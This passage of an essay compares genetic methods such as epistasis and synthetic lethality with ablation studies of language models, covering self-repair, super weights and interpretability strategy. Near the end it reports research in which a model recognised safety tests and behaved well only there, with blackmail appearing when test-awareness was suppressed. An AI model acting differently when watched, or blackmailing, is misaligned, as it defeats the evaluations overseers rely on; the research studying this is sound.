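The typical probability of a correct token fell by about 87%. It would have fallen by about 3% if the effects of the two rows had added up. A researcher who tested the rows separately would have had no reason to examine either one further.

To check whether interactions mattered beyond this pair, the team ablated ten highly active rows, including these two, in 118 combinations. They used 78 combinations to fit formulas for predicting the damage, 20 to tune them and 20 to test them. A formula that gave each row its own fixed contribution explained 58% of the variation in the test combinations. Adding a term for each of the 45 possible pairs raised this to 79%. When the team halved the rows' weights instead of removing them, the two formulas explained 52% and 89%. The formula with pairs also had smaller errors in all 100 reshuffles of the data. Rows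 264 and 294 received the largest pair term, even though none of the 118 combinations removed only those two. This is good evidence that the interaction is real, though it concerns ten rows of one model.

Interactions can also hide damage. In SmolLM2, removing row 161 alone had been disastrous, while removing row 749 alone had done little. The team then removed these rows and row 227 in pairs, with these results for the rise in loss:

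| Rows removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | +71.8 points |
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | −119.5 points |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | −287.3 points |

Removing row 749 almost completely cancelled the damage from removing row 161. Geneticists call it suppression when one mutation cancels the effect of another. If the two rows worked in series, the damage from the first removal would have remained. A programming error that put row 161 back would have given the same result, so the team repeated the measurements with separately written code and got identical values. The model evidently needs row 161 only when row 749 is present, but the team does not know the mechanism.

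### Synthetic lethality

Synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives the loss of either of two genes but dies without both, is the extreme case of a positive interaction. It is useful in cancer research because tumours have often lost some genes. If a tumour has lost one gene of a synthetic lethal pair, a drug that blocks the other could kill the tumour's cells and spare healthy cells, which still have both genes.

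Costanzo and colleagues published the largest map of such interactions in yeast in 2016, in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They combined mutations in nearly all yeast genes, two at a time, and measured how well the double mutants grew. They tested about 23 million pairs, according to the commentary *mSphere of Influence*. *Humanized yeast genetic interaction mapping predicts synthetic lethal interactions of FBXW7* reports that about 550,000 of these had negative interactions, meaning that the double mutant grew worse than expected. That is roughly one pair in 42. Most of these interactions slowed growth but were not lethal.

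Essential genes were hubs with unusually many interactions. The map also helped identify the roles of little-studied genes, because genes that do similar work tend to interact with the same partners. A gene's interactions can therefore be informative even when deleting that gene alone has no visible effect. *Humanized yeast genetic interaction mapping predicts synthetic lethal interactions of FBXW7* matches the stronger negative interactions to human counterparts to propose 10,419 pairs among 1,009 human genes. These predictions need to be tested in human cells, where the same pairs may not interact.

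A harmless deletion is not necessarily a sign of redundancy. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* attributes yeast's survival after most single-gene deletions to many redundancies, but growth experiments by Hillenmeyer and colleagues suggest that some of those genes have no backup and are just not needed in rich medium.

### Compensation in zebrafish

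In the simplest kind of redundancy, the backup is already active before the main component is lost. In other cases, the loss makes the backup more active. Geneticists call this genetic compensation, and the best-known example involves *egfl7*, a gene active in the lining of blood vessels.

*Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes how Rossi and coworkers disrupted the gene *egfl7* in zebrafish by mutation and by knockdown, which reduces a gene's activity. Fish with the mutation had no obvious defects. Fish given the knockdown, using a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that blocks a chosen messenger RNA, had severely malformed blood vessels. This is surprising because a knockdown usually leaves the gene partly active, so it should do less harm than a mutation. The mutants, but not the knockdown fish, had increased the activity of the Emilin genes,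 which, like *egfl7*, encode proteins in the material around cells.

A rival explanation is that the morpholino was toxic or also blocked other genes. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, note that researchers had often explained differences between knockouts and knockdowns this way. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* describes a good test of this explanation on a different gene. A morpholino against *tmem33* was injected into both normal fish and mutants already lacking a working copy of the gene. It could harm the mutants only through side effects, so if side effects explained all the harm, both groups should have suffered equally. The injected mutants grew significantly longer blood vessels than the injected normal fish. At least part of the harm in normal fish therefore came from blocking the gene, and the mutants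 had apparently adjusted to its loss.

The trigger seems to be the faulty messenger RNA. Cells destroy messenger RNA that contains a premature stop signal, and this can lead them to increase the activity of related genes. A morpholino leaves the gene's DNA intact, so it doesn't produce such RNA. But cells don't always respond this way. According to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, the response can be present in older fish and absent in younger ones with the same mutation.

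A related gene can also fail to respond to a loss it could compensate for. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* gives the example of *smyd1b*, whose loss causes muscle disease in zebrafish. Researchers can prevent the disease by making the paralog *smyd1a* more active, but *smyd1a* does not become more active on its own when *smyd1b* is missing.

The epistasis formula does not distinguish a backup that is already working from one that starts working in response to the loss. The damage from removing A, B and both is 0, 0 and 1 whether A and B each do the whole job all the time or B is idle until A is lost. To distinguish these cases, the researcher has to measure what B does before and after removing A.

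### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Network researchers can make this measurement easily because they can read every activation in both runs. When a researcher ablates the name mover heads in the indirect-object circuit, the backup heads receive different input and begin to copy the correct name, although their weights have not changed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) argue in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that these heads are not specialised backups, since they also copy names in ordinary text when nothing is ablated. The heads are in later layers than the name movers, and they began to copy names when the researchers gave them the running total that the name movers normally receive. One explanation is that the running total carries a signal that a name needs copying, and that the name movers cancel this signal once they have copied the name. If the name movers are ablated,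 the signal remains and later heads respond to it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they ablated whole attention blocks one at a time and recorded every block's direct effect before and after each ablation. A block's direct effect is what it adds to a token's logit, leaving out its influence on later blocks.

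"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports two ways a language model compensated when an attention block was ablated. First, another attention block could contribute more than usual, as the one in layer 20 did when the one in layer 18 was ablated. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Second, several late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's most likely token, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

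An example with invented numbers shows how this misleads someone who looks only at the output. Suppose an attention block adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit. After the researcher ablates it, a later attention block adds 0.9 more than before, and a later feedforward block subtracts 0.5 less. The logit falls by

2.0 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.6.

The researcher would record an effect of 0.6 for a block that contributed 2.0 in the intact model. Researchers call the other 1.4, or 70% of the block's contribution, self-repair.

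Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that still work when a component fails, but they did not test this.

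### How much of self-repair is really repair

The feedforward response may be a reaction to the component's output rather than a backup for it. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that reacts by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the first also removes the reaction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. The formula counts the other 0.7*x* as self-repair, but no other component has taken over the first one's function. Most of the first component's contribution was already being cancelled before it was removed, so 0.3*x* is arguably the better measure of how much it matters.

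Rushing and Nanda also found that normalisation causes some self-repair. Before a transformer computes its logits, it normalises the final running total, dividing it by a number that depends on the total's overall size. Ablating a head often makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the total has a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, of which the head directly supplies 1, and the ablation enlarges everything else by 5%. The new logit is 9 × 1.05 = 9.45, a fall of 0.55 instead of 1, even though no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they regard this as only a rough guide.

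This affects the choice of ablation. For one head, zero ablation made the total smaller on every token examined, compared with about 91% of tokens for resample ablation. Zero ablation can therefore overstate how well a model compensates for a removed component. Keeping the divisor at its original value during the experiment removes the problem.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. The 70% figure is therefore best read as a result about whole attention blocks on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda also noticed informally that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to be repaired.

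Circuit discovery can tolerate some partial repair because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and one of these may still stand out after losing most of its measured effect. Heads near the threshold are more likely to be missed, as are heads with a complete backup. If two heads are interchangeable, a circuit with only one of them can still be perfectly faithful, so the usual faithfulness test doesn't reveal the other.

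### The number of combinations

The obvious solution is to test every pair. With *n* components there are

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2 pairs,

and this number grows quickly:

| Components | Number | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 |
| Edges in GPT-2 small | 32,000 | about 512 million |
| Blocks of weights in Zephyr | 1.7 million | about 1.45 trillion |

Testing all pairs of heads is practical, but testing all pairs of edges would take about 59 days for a single prompt at 100 tests a second. Testing pairs may not be enough, because if any one of three components can do the same job, performance doesn't drop until all three are removed, and 144 heads form 487,344 groups of three.

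Towlson and Barabási (2019), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, used the worm's wiring diagram to calculate the effects of removing neurons instead of running the experiments. For each of the 38,781 pairs and 3,580,779 groups of three among 279 neurons, they calculated how many muscles the remaining neurons could still control independently. Apart from one trivial case in which they removed both input neurons, only 57 pairs reduced this number when neither neuron did so alone. These are predictions, but real examples exist. Earlier researchers had found that worms can still move backwards after losing either of two classes of neuron, AVA or AVD, but not after losing both. If such pairs are as rare in other systems, an exhaustive search will mostly test pairs that do not interact.

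Testing only pairs in which at least one part has a visible effect alone saves time, but it misses every pair of fully interchangeable parts, because changing either part alone has no visible effect. In yeast this shortcut would still catch many interactions, because genes that affect growth by themselves tend to have more of them. Attribution patching can't detect interactions, because its linear estimate for two changes together is always the sum of the estimates for each change, which makes the estimated interaction zero.

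### Removing several components at once

Anfang, Haj Yahya and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting redundant gene families*, chose which related genes to knock out together in the plant *Arabidopsis* by their similarity. They designed each CRISPR guide to match a stretch of DNA shared by members of a gene family, usually two or three. Their library targeted 707 genes from 114 families, mostly genes for proteins that move nutrients into and around the plant. They grew over 1,000 plant lines from it.

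One of their screens, which used guides active only in the outer layers of the root, produced stunted plants with damage to both *SULTR1;1* and *SULTR1;2*, which take up sulphate from the soil. Neither single mutant is visibly stunted, so the two genes appear to be redundant. The same screen also produced pale, small plants with guides against *IRT1* and *IRT2*, which are involved in iron uptake. These looked like plants lacking only *IRT1*, while plants lacking only *IRT2* look normal. Here d(AB) equals d(A) and d(B) is zero, so the genes do not interact, and *IRT2* does not act as a backup when *IRT1* is gone. The single mutants were needed to tell these two cases apart.

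The plant method depends on knowing which genes are related, so it will miss a backup from an unrelated gene. Network components do not descend from common ancestors, so researchers would have to group them some other way, such as by what heads attend to and copy, or perhaps by how similar their weights are. Rows 161 and 749 of SmolLM2, which cancelled each other's damage, had the most similar weights of the 19,900 pairs that Tzanakakis and colleagues compared in that layer. This is only one example, and they could not explain it.

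Choosing groups at random requires no such knowledge. If a researcher ablates 14 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at a time, each run covers 91 pairs. After about 340 runs with new random groups, each pair has been ablated together three times on average, and by the formula from the fly screen, about 5% of pairs have been missed. Testing every pair separately would take 10,296 runs. However, removing 14 heads does damage for many reasons, so a weak interaction may be hard to spot, and the researcher still has to split suspicious groups into smaller ones and retest them.

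Another approach is to let an optimiser choose the group. The researcher gives each component a number *m*, from 0 for fully ablated to 1 for intact, and mixes its activity accordingly:

activity used = *m* × original activity + (1 − *m*) × replacement activity

Gradient descent then adjusts all these numbers together to minimise

damage to the behaviour + λ × (sum of all the *m*s),

where λ is the price of keeping a component. This takes interactions into account because the optimiser always measures the damage from the whole combination. With two interchangeable parts and λ = 0.1, keeping both costs 0.2, keeping one costs 0.1 and keeping neither costs 1. The optimiser therefore keeps one and discards the other, which is right for finding a small working circuit but hides the backup.

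To find both parts, the researcher has to search instead for the smallest group whose removal breaks the behaviour. This search is harder for gradient descent. While both parts are intact, turning either down slightly does no damage, so the gradient is zero and does not move the optimiser towards the pair. Starting from many random, partly ablated versions of the network can help, because once A is mostly off, turning B down begins to damage the behaviour. However, each successful search finds only one damaging group, and a failed search does not show that there are no others.

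## Components with many roles and components the whole system needs

A component that seems useless may have a backup. The opposite mistake starts from a dramatic result. A researcher removes component X, behaviour Y disappears, and the researcher concludes that X is for Y. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The organism or network does Y with X in place and stops doing it without X.
2. Removing X did not cause the loss by some side effect, such as hitting another gene or pushing later layers outside their normal range.
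3. Most other behaviours survive the loss of X.
4. X has no other important roles.

The first two premises support only the weaker conclusion that Y needs X under the conditions of the experiment. Cutting a radio's power cable stops the news, but it also stops the music, so the cable is not for news. Someone who tests only Y has no evidence for premises 3 and 4.

Hiesinger and Hassan (2005) go further in *Genetics in the Age of Systems Biology*. They argue that finding that the loss of a gene causes a phenotype is interesting only once geneticists can explain how the gene works with others to produce the phenotype, and why it does so in one context but not in another. This seems too strict for the start of a project, when any such gene is a useful lead, but it is a fair standard for a claim about function.

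### Genes, neurons and heads with several roles

Pleiotropy makes the fourth premise false. Mei and Singson give the example of the worm gene *spe-6*. In worms with loss-of-function alleles of this gene, the cells that should become sperm do not complete meiosis (the divisions that halve the number of chromosomes) or properly assemble the sperm's internal skeleton. A geneticist who studied only these worms would conclude that *spe-6* is for the early steps of making sperm.

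If a strong mutation stops cells at an early step, geneticists cannot tell whether the cells need the gene later. They found that *spe-6* also helps control activation, when a round, immobile sperm cell becomes able to crawl, by studying weaker mutations that leave the gene partly working. Such mutations are rare, so a forward screen may easily miss a gene's second role.

Polysemantic neurons resemble pleiotropic genes only loosely, because polysemanticity usually describes what activates a neuron, while pleiotropy describes what changes when a gene changes. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to both academic citations and Korean text, but this alone doesn't show that the model needs the neuron for either.

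The neuron may also be the wrong unit of analysis. If the network represents citations and Korean as two directions that both involve this neuron, ablating it removes part of each, so both behaviours can suffer even if nothing in the network has two roles. A better genetic comparison would be a deletion that removes parts of two neighbouring genes, which could look like the loss of one pleiotropic gene until someone mapped it. A researcher can test for this in a network by ablating the two directions separately and checking whether each ablation impairs only one behaviour.

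Attention heads that a model reuses across tasks are closer to pleiotropic genes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two circuits in GPT-2 Medium. One is for the indirect-object task, in which the model has to name Mary and not John. The other is for a task in which the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

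Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy one of the candidate answers. The circuits differ mainly in the heads between these two groups. In the names task, three heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while in the colours task three other heads steer them towards the right object.

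The overlap with less similar tasks was much smaller:

| Circuit | Shared with the colours circuit | Shared with the names circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than (18 components) | 4 (22%) | 3 (17%) |
| Capital cities (16 components) | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) |

These percentages count shared parts as a fraction of one circuit, while the 78% is a fraction of all the heads in either circuit. They would be lower still if counted the same way as the 78%. Merullo and colleagues chose the colours task partly because it seemed to need a similar strategy, so 78% is not a typical figure for two tasks.

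This sharing of heads between tasks may not hold in larger models either. When the team compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the XL heads did the same kind of copying on both tasks. Later work suggests that neurons are shared too. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, who found that groups of neurons for one kind of fact can also serve other kinds, and that deactivating one group can affect the others.

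A researcher who ablated a copying head and tested only the names task might call it an indirect-object head. "Copies whatever it attends to" would be a better description because it covers both tasks. Similarly, some pleiotropic genes make one protein that does the same chemical job in several tissues. Others, like the polysemantic neuron, may do things with no obvious connection.

Ablation can also miss what a head can do. In the colours task, the three heads that steer copying away from a name were active but unhelpful, and patching them slightly improved the model's lead. Merullo and colleagues then forced these heads, plus one that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. The model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This rise alone is weak evidence, because the intervention in effect supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The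 copying heads' reduced attention to the wrong colours is better evidence, because it matches what happens in the names circuit.

### Lethal mutations and temperature-sensitive mutants

The third premise fails when everything depends on X. Suppose a fly needs a gene to form its body and later to form memories. An embryo without the gene dies, so nobody can test its memory. The geneticist learns that the gene is essential but learns nothing about its role in memory.

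Even the kind of failure a mutation causes can be hard to identify. In worms with a mutated *spe-49* gene, the sperm fail to fertilise the eggs. Mei and Singson report that researchers first named the gene *let-479*, classing it as lethal, because they thought the mutants' embryos were dying.

One solution is a temperature-sensitive mutation, which leaves a protein working at one temperature but not at a higher one. Leland Hartwell used such mutations in yeast from the late 1960s. He and his colleagues grew mutant cells at a temperature where they divided normally, then warmed them to disable the protein and watched what happened. Because the cells were healthy until they were warmed, the researchers could study essential genes.

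The stage at which the cells stopped dividing also gave evidence of what the mutated gene did. A yeast culture contains cells at every stage of division, and the size of a cell's bud shows roughly which stage it has reached. Cells that lose something general, such as their energy supply, tend to stop at whatever stage they are in. But in some of Hartwell's mutants, the cells all continued to the same stage and stopped there, which suggested that the gene was needed for a particular step of division. Counting dead cells would not have distinguished these mutants from the rest.

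Worm geneticists used the same idea to study sterility, because sterile worms survive but can't be bred. In a 1976 screen that Mei and Singson describe, Hirsh and Vanderslice raised families of worms at 16°C and moved some members of each family to 25°C. If the warm worms were sterile, their cool siblings could still continue the line. The screen covered about 7,700 families and produced 223 temperature-sensitive mutants, 24 of which had defective sperm. However, only 5–10% of sterile mutants are temperature-sensitive, and some genes may never yield such a mutation.

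Researchers can use chemicals for a similar purpose. Serrano, Kombrink and Meesters (2015), in *Considerations for designing chemical screening strategies in plant biology*, explain that a researcher can wait to add an inhibitor until a plant is past the stage at which losing the protein would kill it. The researcher can also vary the dose, or wash the chemical out to see whether the plant recovers.

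A network researcher can limit an ablation to one token position or halve a component's activity without a special mutation. But some ablations still act much like lethal mutations, because the model produces only gibberish and fails every test, whatever the component normally does.

### Super weights and critical neurons

The most extreme case of a component the whole system needs is a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found such a weight in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. They measured the damage from removing it partly by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among six tokens.

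| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other very large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size does not explain the difference. Most of the models the team examined had three or fewer super weights, and none had more than six. All of these weights were in the down matrices of feedforward blocks, usually in an early layer.

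The super weight in Llama2-7b writes to place 2533 in the running total, and the one in Mistral 7B writes to place 2070. Massive activations occur at both places. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces the one in Llama-2 to neuron 7890, which reacts strongly to the first token. The super weight connects this neuron to place 2533. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many feedforward blocks, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these blocks are also pivotal.

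Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons in 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They added noise to the input and ranked neurons by how much their activity changed. Then they set the top-ranked neurons to zero one by one, in order of rank, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Most of the neurons they found were in down matrices, so these were probably more like the rows that Tzanakakis and colleagues zeroed than like ordinary neurons.

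| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The perplexity rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude was in Gemma-7B, although the paper's summary mentions it in the same sentence as the 72-billion-weight model. The larger model's perplexity rose about 2,200-fold. Gemma's result is far worse than if it had given every token in its vocabulary equal probability, so the damaged model was assigning high probability to wrong tokens.

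Qin and colleagues found that perplexity often stayed nearly normal as they removed the first few neurons and then jumped. They infer that the critical neurons work as a unit and compensate for one another. That would be a strong case of epistasis, but each point on their curves shows the combined effect of all the removals so far. The last neuron removed before the jump might have done most of the damage on its own. To find out, a researcher would have to remove that neuron alone and also restore the earlier ones one by one.

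### Computing language or keeping activity in range

In three of the largest models, removing the critical neurons reduced the scores on seven benchmarks to zero. The benchmarks covered knowledge, science, coding, mathematics and instruction following, so Qin and colleagues conclude that the neurons control core language processing.

The seven zeros are weaker evidence than they look because they mostly measure the same failure. The damaged Llama model responded to simple questions with rows of slashes, and the scoring required a recognisable answer. One science benchmark has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and a zero there means the model was not giving usable answers at all. The zeros therefore can't show whether the model lost its knowledge, its reasoning or just its ability to produce text.

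An experiment in the paper's appendix is more revealing. Qin and colleagues multiplied the activity of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by different factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3.85 million |
| −1 | 25.8 |

Reversing the sign of the neurons' activity did far less damage than setting the activity to zero, so its size evidently matters much more than its sign. This also suggests that the neurons don't carry detailed information about the text, because reversing the sign should then have done at least as much harm as setting the activity to zero.

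Normalisation may explain this if these neurons help produce the very large values in the running total. Suppose the total has four entries, 1, 1, 1 and 100, and the model divides them by their root mean square, which is about 50. The three small entries become 0.02. If the last entry is −100 instead, the divisor is the same and the small entries still become 0.02. If it is 50, they become 0.04. But if it is 0, the divisor falls to 0.87 and the small entries become 1.15, about 58 times as large as the later layers normally receive. This pattern fits the mild effects of halving and reversing, but not the sudden jump between 0.5 and 0.3.

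Other evidence suggests that these parts mainly regulate activity. The earlier test with average values showed that Llama2-7b needs its massive activations to be large but not to vary with the text. Sun and colleagues (2026) describe these activations as implicit parameters, which act much like extra fixed weights. They also found that changing the normalisation design suppressed the extreme values with no measurable loss in language modelling. A model can therefore learn language without massive activations, even though a model that has learned to use them may collapse when they are removed.

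The function of the regulation is less clear. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations arise abruptly in one layer and then constrain attention in later ones. Many heads in these models attend mostly to the first token, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes two explanations for this. The first token may absorb attention that a head does not need for other tokens, or attending to it may keep information from different tokens from mixing too much across layers.

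The super weight probably does more than keep activity in range. Removing it from Llama-7B cut the massive activation by 75%, and restoring that activation recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy. That recovery figure may be too high, because two of the seven test scores after the restoration match the intact model's to two decimal places. This is odd for such a damaged model and may be a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the massive activation explains only part of the super weight's importance, and the weight also affects the same place in the running total at other tokens.

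### Telling a specific role from general damage

To check whether component X matters for behaviour Y in particular, researchers can test other behaviours that should not need X. If they all fail too, there is little reason to connect X with Y specifically. But a behaviour may survive only because its test is easier. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that removing super weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, while its accuracy on school science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The questions only required the model to score the right answer above three wrong ones, which it may manage even when it can no longer write, so this result does not show that the weights are for writing and not for knowledge. In the smaller OLMo-1B, accuracy on the same questions fell to 27%, close to guessing.

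Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first task and spares the second, while another injury does the reverse. Here is an example with invented numbers for a network, using 200 questions per task:

| Heads ablated | Capital cities | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| Group A | 50% | 78% |
| Group B | 88% | 55% |

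Ablating group A lowers the score on capitals by 40 points and on subtraction by 2, while ablating group B lowers capitals by 2 and subtraction by 25. The group A result therefore can't be explained just by the capitals task being more fragile. If any damage showed up there first, ablating group B would also have hurt capitals more than subtraction.

To see why, suppose that both ablations did only general damage, and that more damage never improves a score. The capitals score fell more when A was removed, so removing A must have done more damage, but the subtraction score fell more when B was removed, which implies the opposite. The two assumptions therefore cannot both be true. With 200 questions, differences of 2 points could easily be chance, but differences of 25 and 40 points could not.

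This is good evidence that the two groups contribute differently to the two tasks. It doesn't show that A is used only for capitals, since A might also matter for rhyming or for French. The two tasks may also share many other heads. The opposite effects that Hu and colleagues found on Zephyr's descriptions and multiple-choice answers are harder to interpret, because the two tests also differed in length and format.

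Removing comparable components at random tests whether any similar damage would have the same effect. In the colours task, Merullo and colleagues stopped three heads from attending to the question, and the model's accuracy fell to 35%, about what it would get by guessing among the three colours. When they did the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers, accuracy averaged 49.9%, almost exactly the normal figure. This supports the claim that the model uses the original three heads to identify which object the question is about.

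If a removed component is unusually active, removing the same number of other components is not an adequate control. It can be better to match the amount of damage. Without its super weight, Llama-7B assigned "the" about twice its usual probability and commas about ten times theirs. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress common function words. But any damage that stops a model from using the context might make it predict common words. A researcher could test this by damaging other parts of the model until its perplexity also reached about 1,200. If "the" and commas became just as likely, the effect would be a symptom of general damage.

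Partial suppression can reveal a role that complete removal hides, as the weaker alleles of *spe-6* did. Perplexity stayed close to normal with the critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at half strength, so the model could presumably still attempt all seven benchmarks. A large drop on only one benchmark would suggest a specific role, while small drops on all seven would suggest a general one. Suppressing a component only on certain inputs or at certain token positions works similarly, because it leaves the rest of the run intact.

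A rescue mainly tests the second premise. Restoring a component that the whole system needs also restores the behavior, just as plugging a radio back in brings back the news, so an ordinary rescue can't show that X has a specific role. A rescue limited to one place is more informative. Restoring row 2371 at only the first position repaired GENERator, which showed where the model needed the row, but not what the row does there.

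## Choosing a starting point and combining the two

Backups, shared components and general damage complicate both strategies, so they give little reason to prefer one to the other. The choice depends more on what the researcher already knows. A researcher who can describe a behaviour can search for its causes, but one who suspects that a model does something unexpected, and can't say what, may have to look through its components first.

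### The case for starting from a behaviour

The argument for the behaviour-first strategy has three premises:

1. People study a network because of something it does or might do.
2. Most components hardly affect any one behaviour, so a researcher who picks components first will mostly study irrelevant ones.
3. Researchers can measure a behaviour, so they can tell whether an explanation or a fix works.

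Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind holds a similar view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025), the team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. It now recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then finding a proxy task, something measurable in today's models that stands in for that problem. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, and adding complexity only when these fail.

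The team's main example is Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic tested the model for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers don't want, such as blackmail. The measured rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for "this is a test" while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and dictionary features did not outperform it.

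The 8% figure is informative only if the vector removed the model's awareness of the test and did not cause bad behaviour in some other way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this check as a core difficulty. Counting how often the model mentions being tested is not enough, because several vectors stopped it from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone.

In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) had already argued for studying behaviour. He had spent six months on interpretability, including a search for circuits behind refusal in a small Google model that found little of interest. He preferred experiments such as those on the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

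Tan compares mechanistic interpretability to curing diseases by understanding every gene. He likens his preferred work to testing treatments and seeing which ones help. He grants that the genetic approach is very powerful when it works, and that the effort it takes can be spread over many uses. His contrast differs from the one between reverse and forward genetics, because a forward geneticist is still looking for genes, while a doctor who tests treatments may never look at one. When a commenter objected that the experiments Tan admired had little to do with a model's internals, Tan agreed that he really cared about how outputs depend on inputs. His argument therefore supports the first and third premises, but not the search for components that follows in a forward study.

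The main objection to the behaviour-first strategy is that researchers can test only the behaviours they have thought of. The problem is worse if a model recognises tests, because it may behave well in all of them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei compares trying to detect deception from a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists.

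Nanda's team partly answers this by pointing out that researchers can look at behaviour without a hypothesis. The team read through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training and found some awareness of being evaluated, along with stranger outputs such as "My trust in reality is fading". Reading widely makes surprises more likely, but it shows only what the model did in those records, so researchers would miss a behaviour that appears later, in conditions the training never included.

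### The case for starting from components

The component-first strategy also rests on three premises:

1. Researchers can build a catalogue of components once and use it for many questions.
2. A catalogue can include things that nobody would have searched for.
3. The catalogue covers enough of the network, and its labels are accurate enough, for researchers to rely on it.

Amodei holds a strong version of this view. He hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI that would check a model for a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, and he would bet on reaching this within five to ten years. Chris Olah, who helped found the field, had earlier presented Anthropic's research on superposition as a foundation for such aims. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes what might become possible if researchers could overcome superposition.

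The third premise is the weakest. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the catalogue covers about 3% of the concepts. Both numbers are rough, since the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. Labels can also be wrong outside a feature's strongest examples, and most entries will be irrelevant to any given question.

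Nanda's team tested what such catalogues are good for. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with few features, but it learned more by trying to use them. The team expected a classifier built from a few features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Using features to make models forget information also worked poorly.

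Features did help researchers find things they had not expected. Two researchers the team supervised were studying why models make up facts when they found features that were active on people or things the model could recall facts about, and others that were active on those it couldn't. Steering with these features made models invent answers when they would otherwise have said they didn't know, or say they didn't know the answers to simple questions. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses but do worse than steering vectors and probes when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

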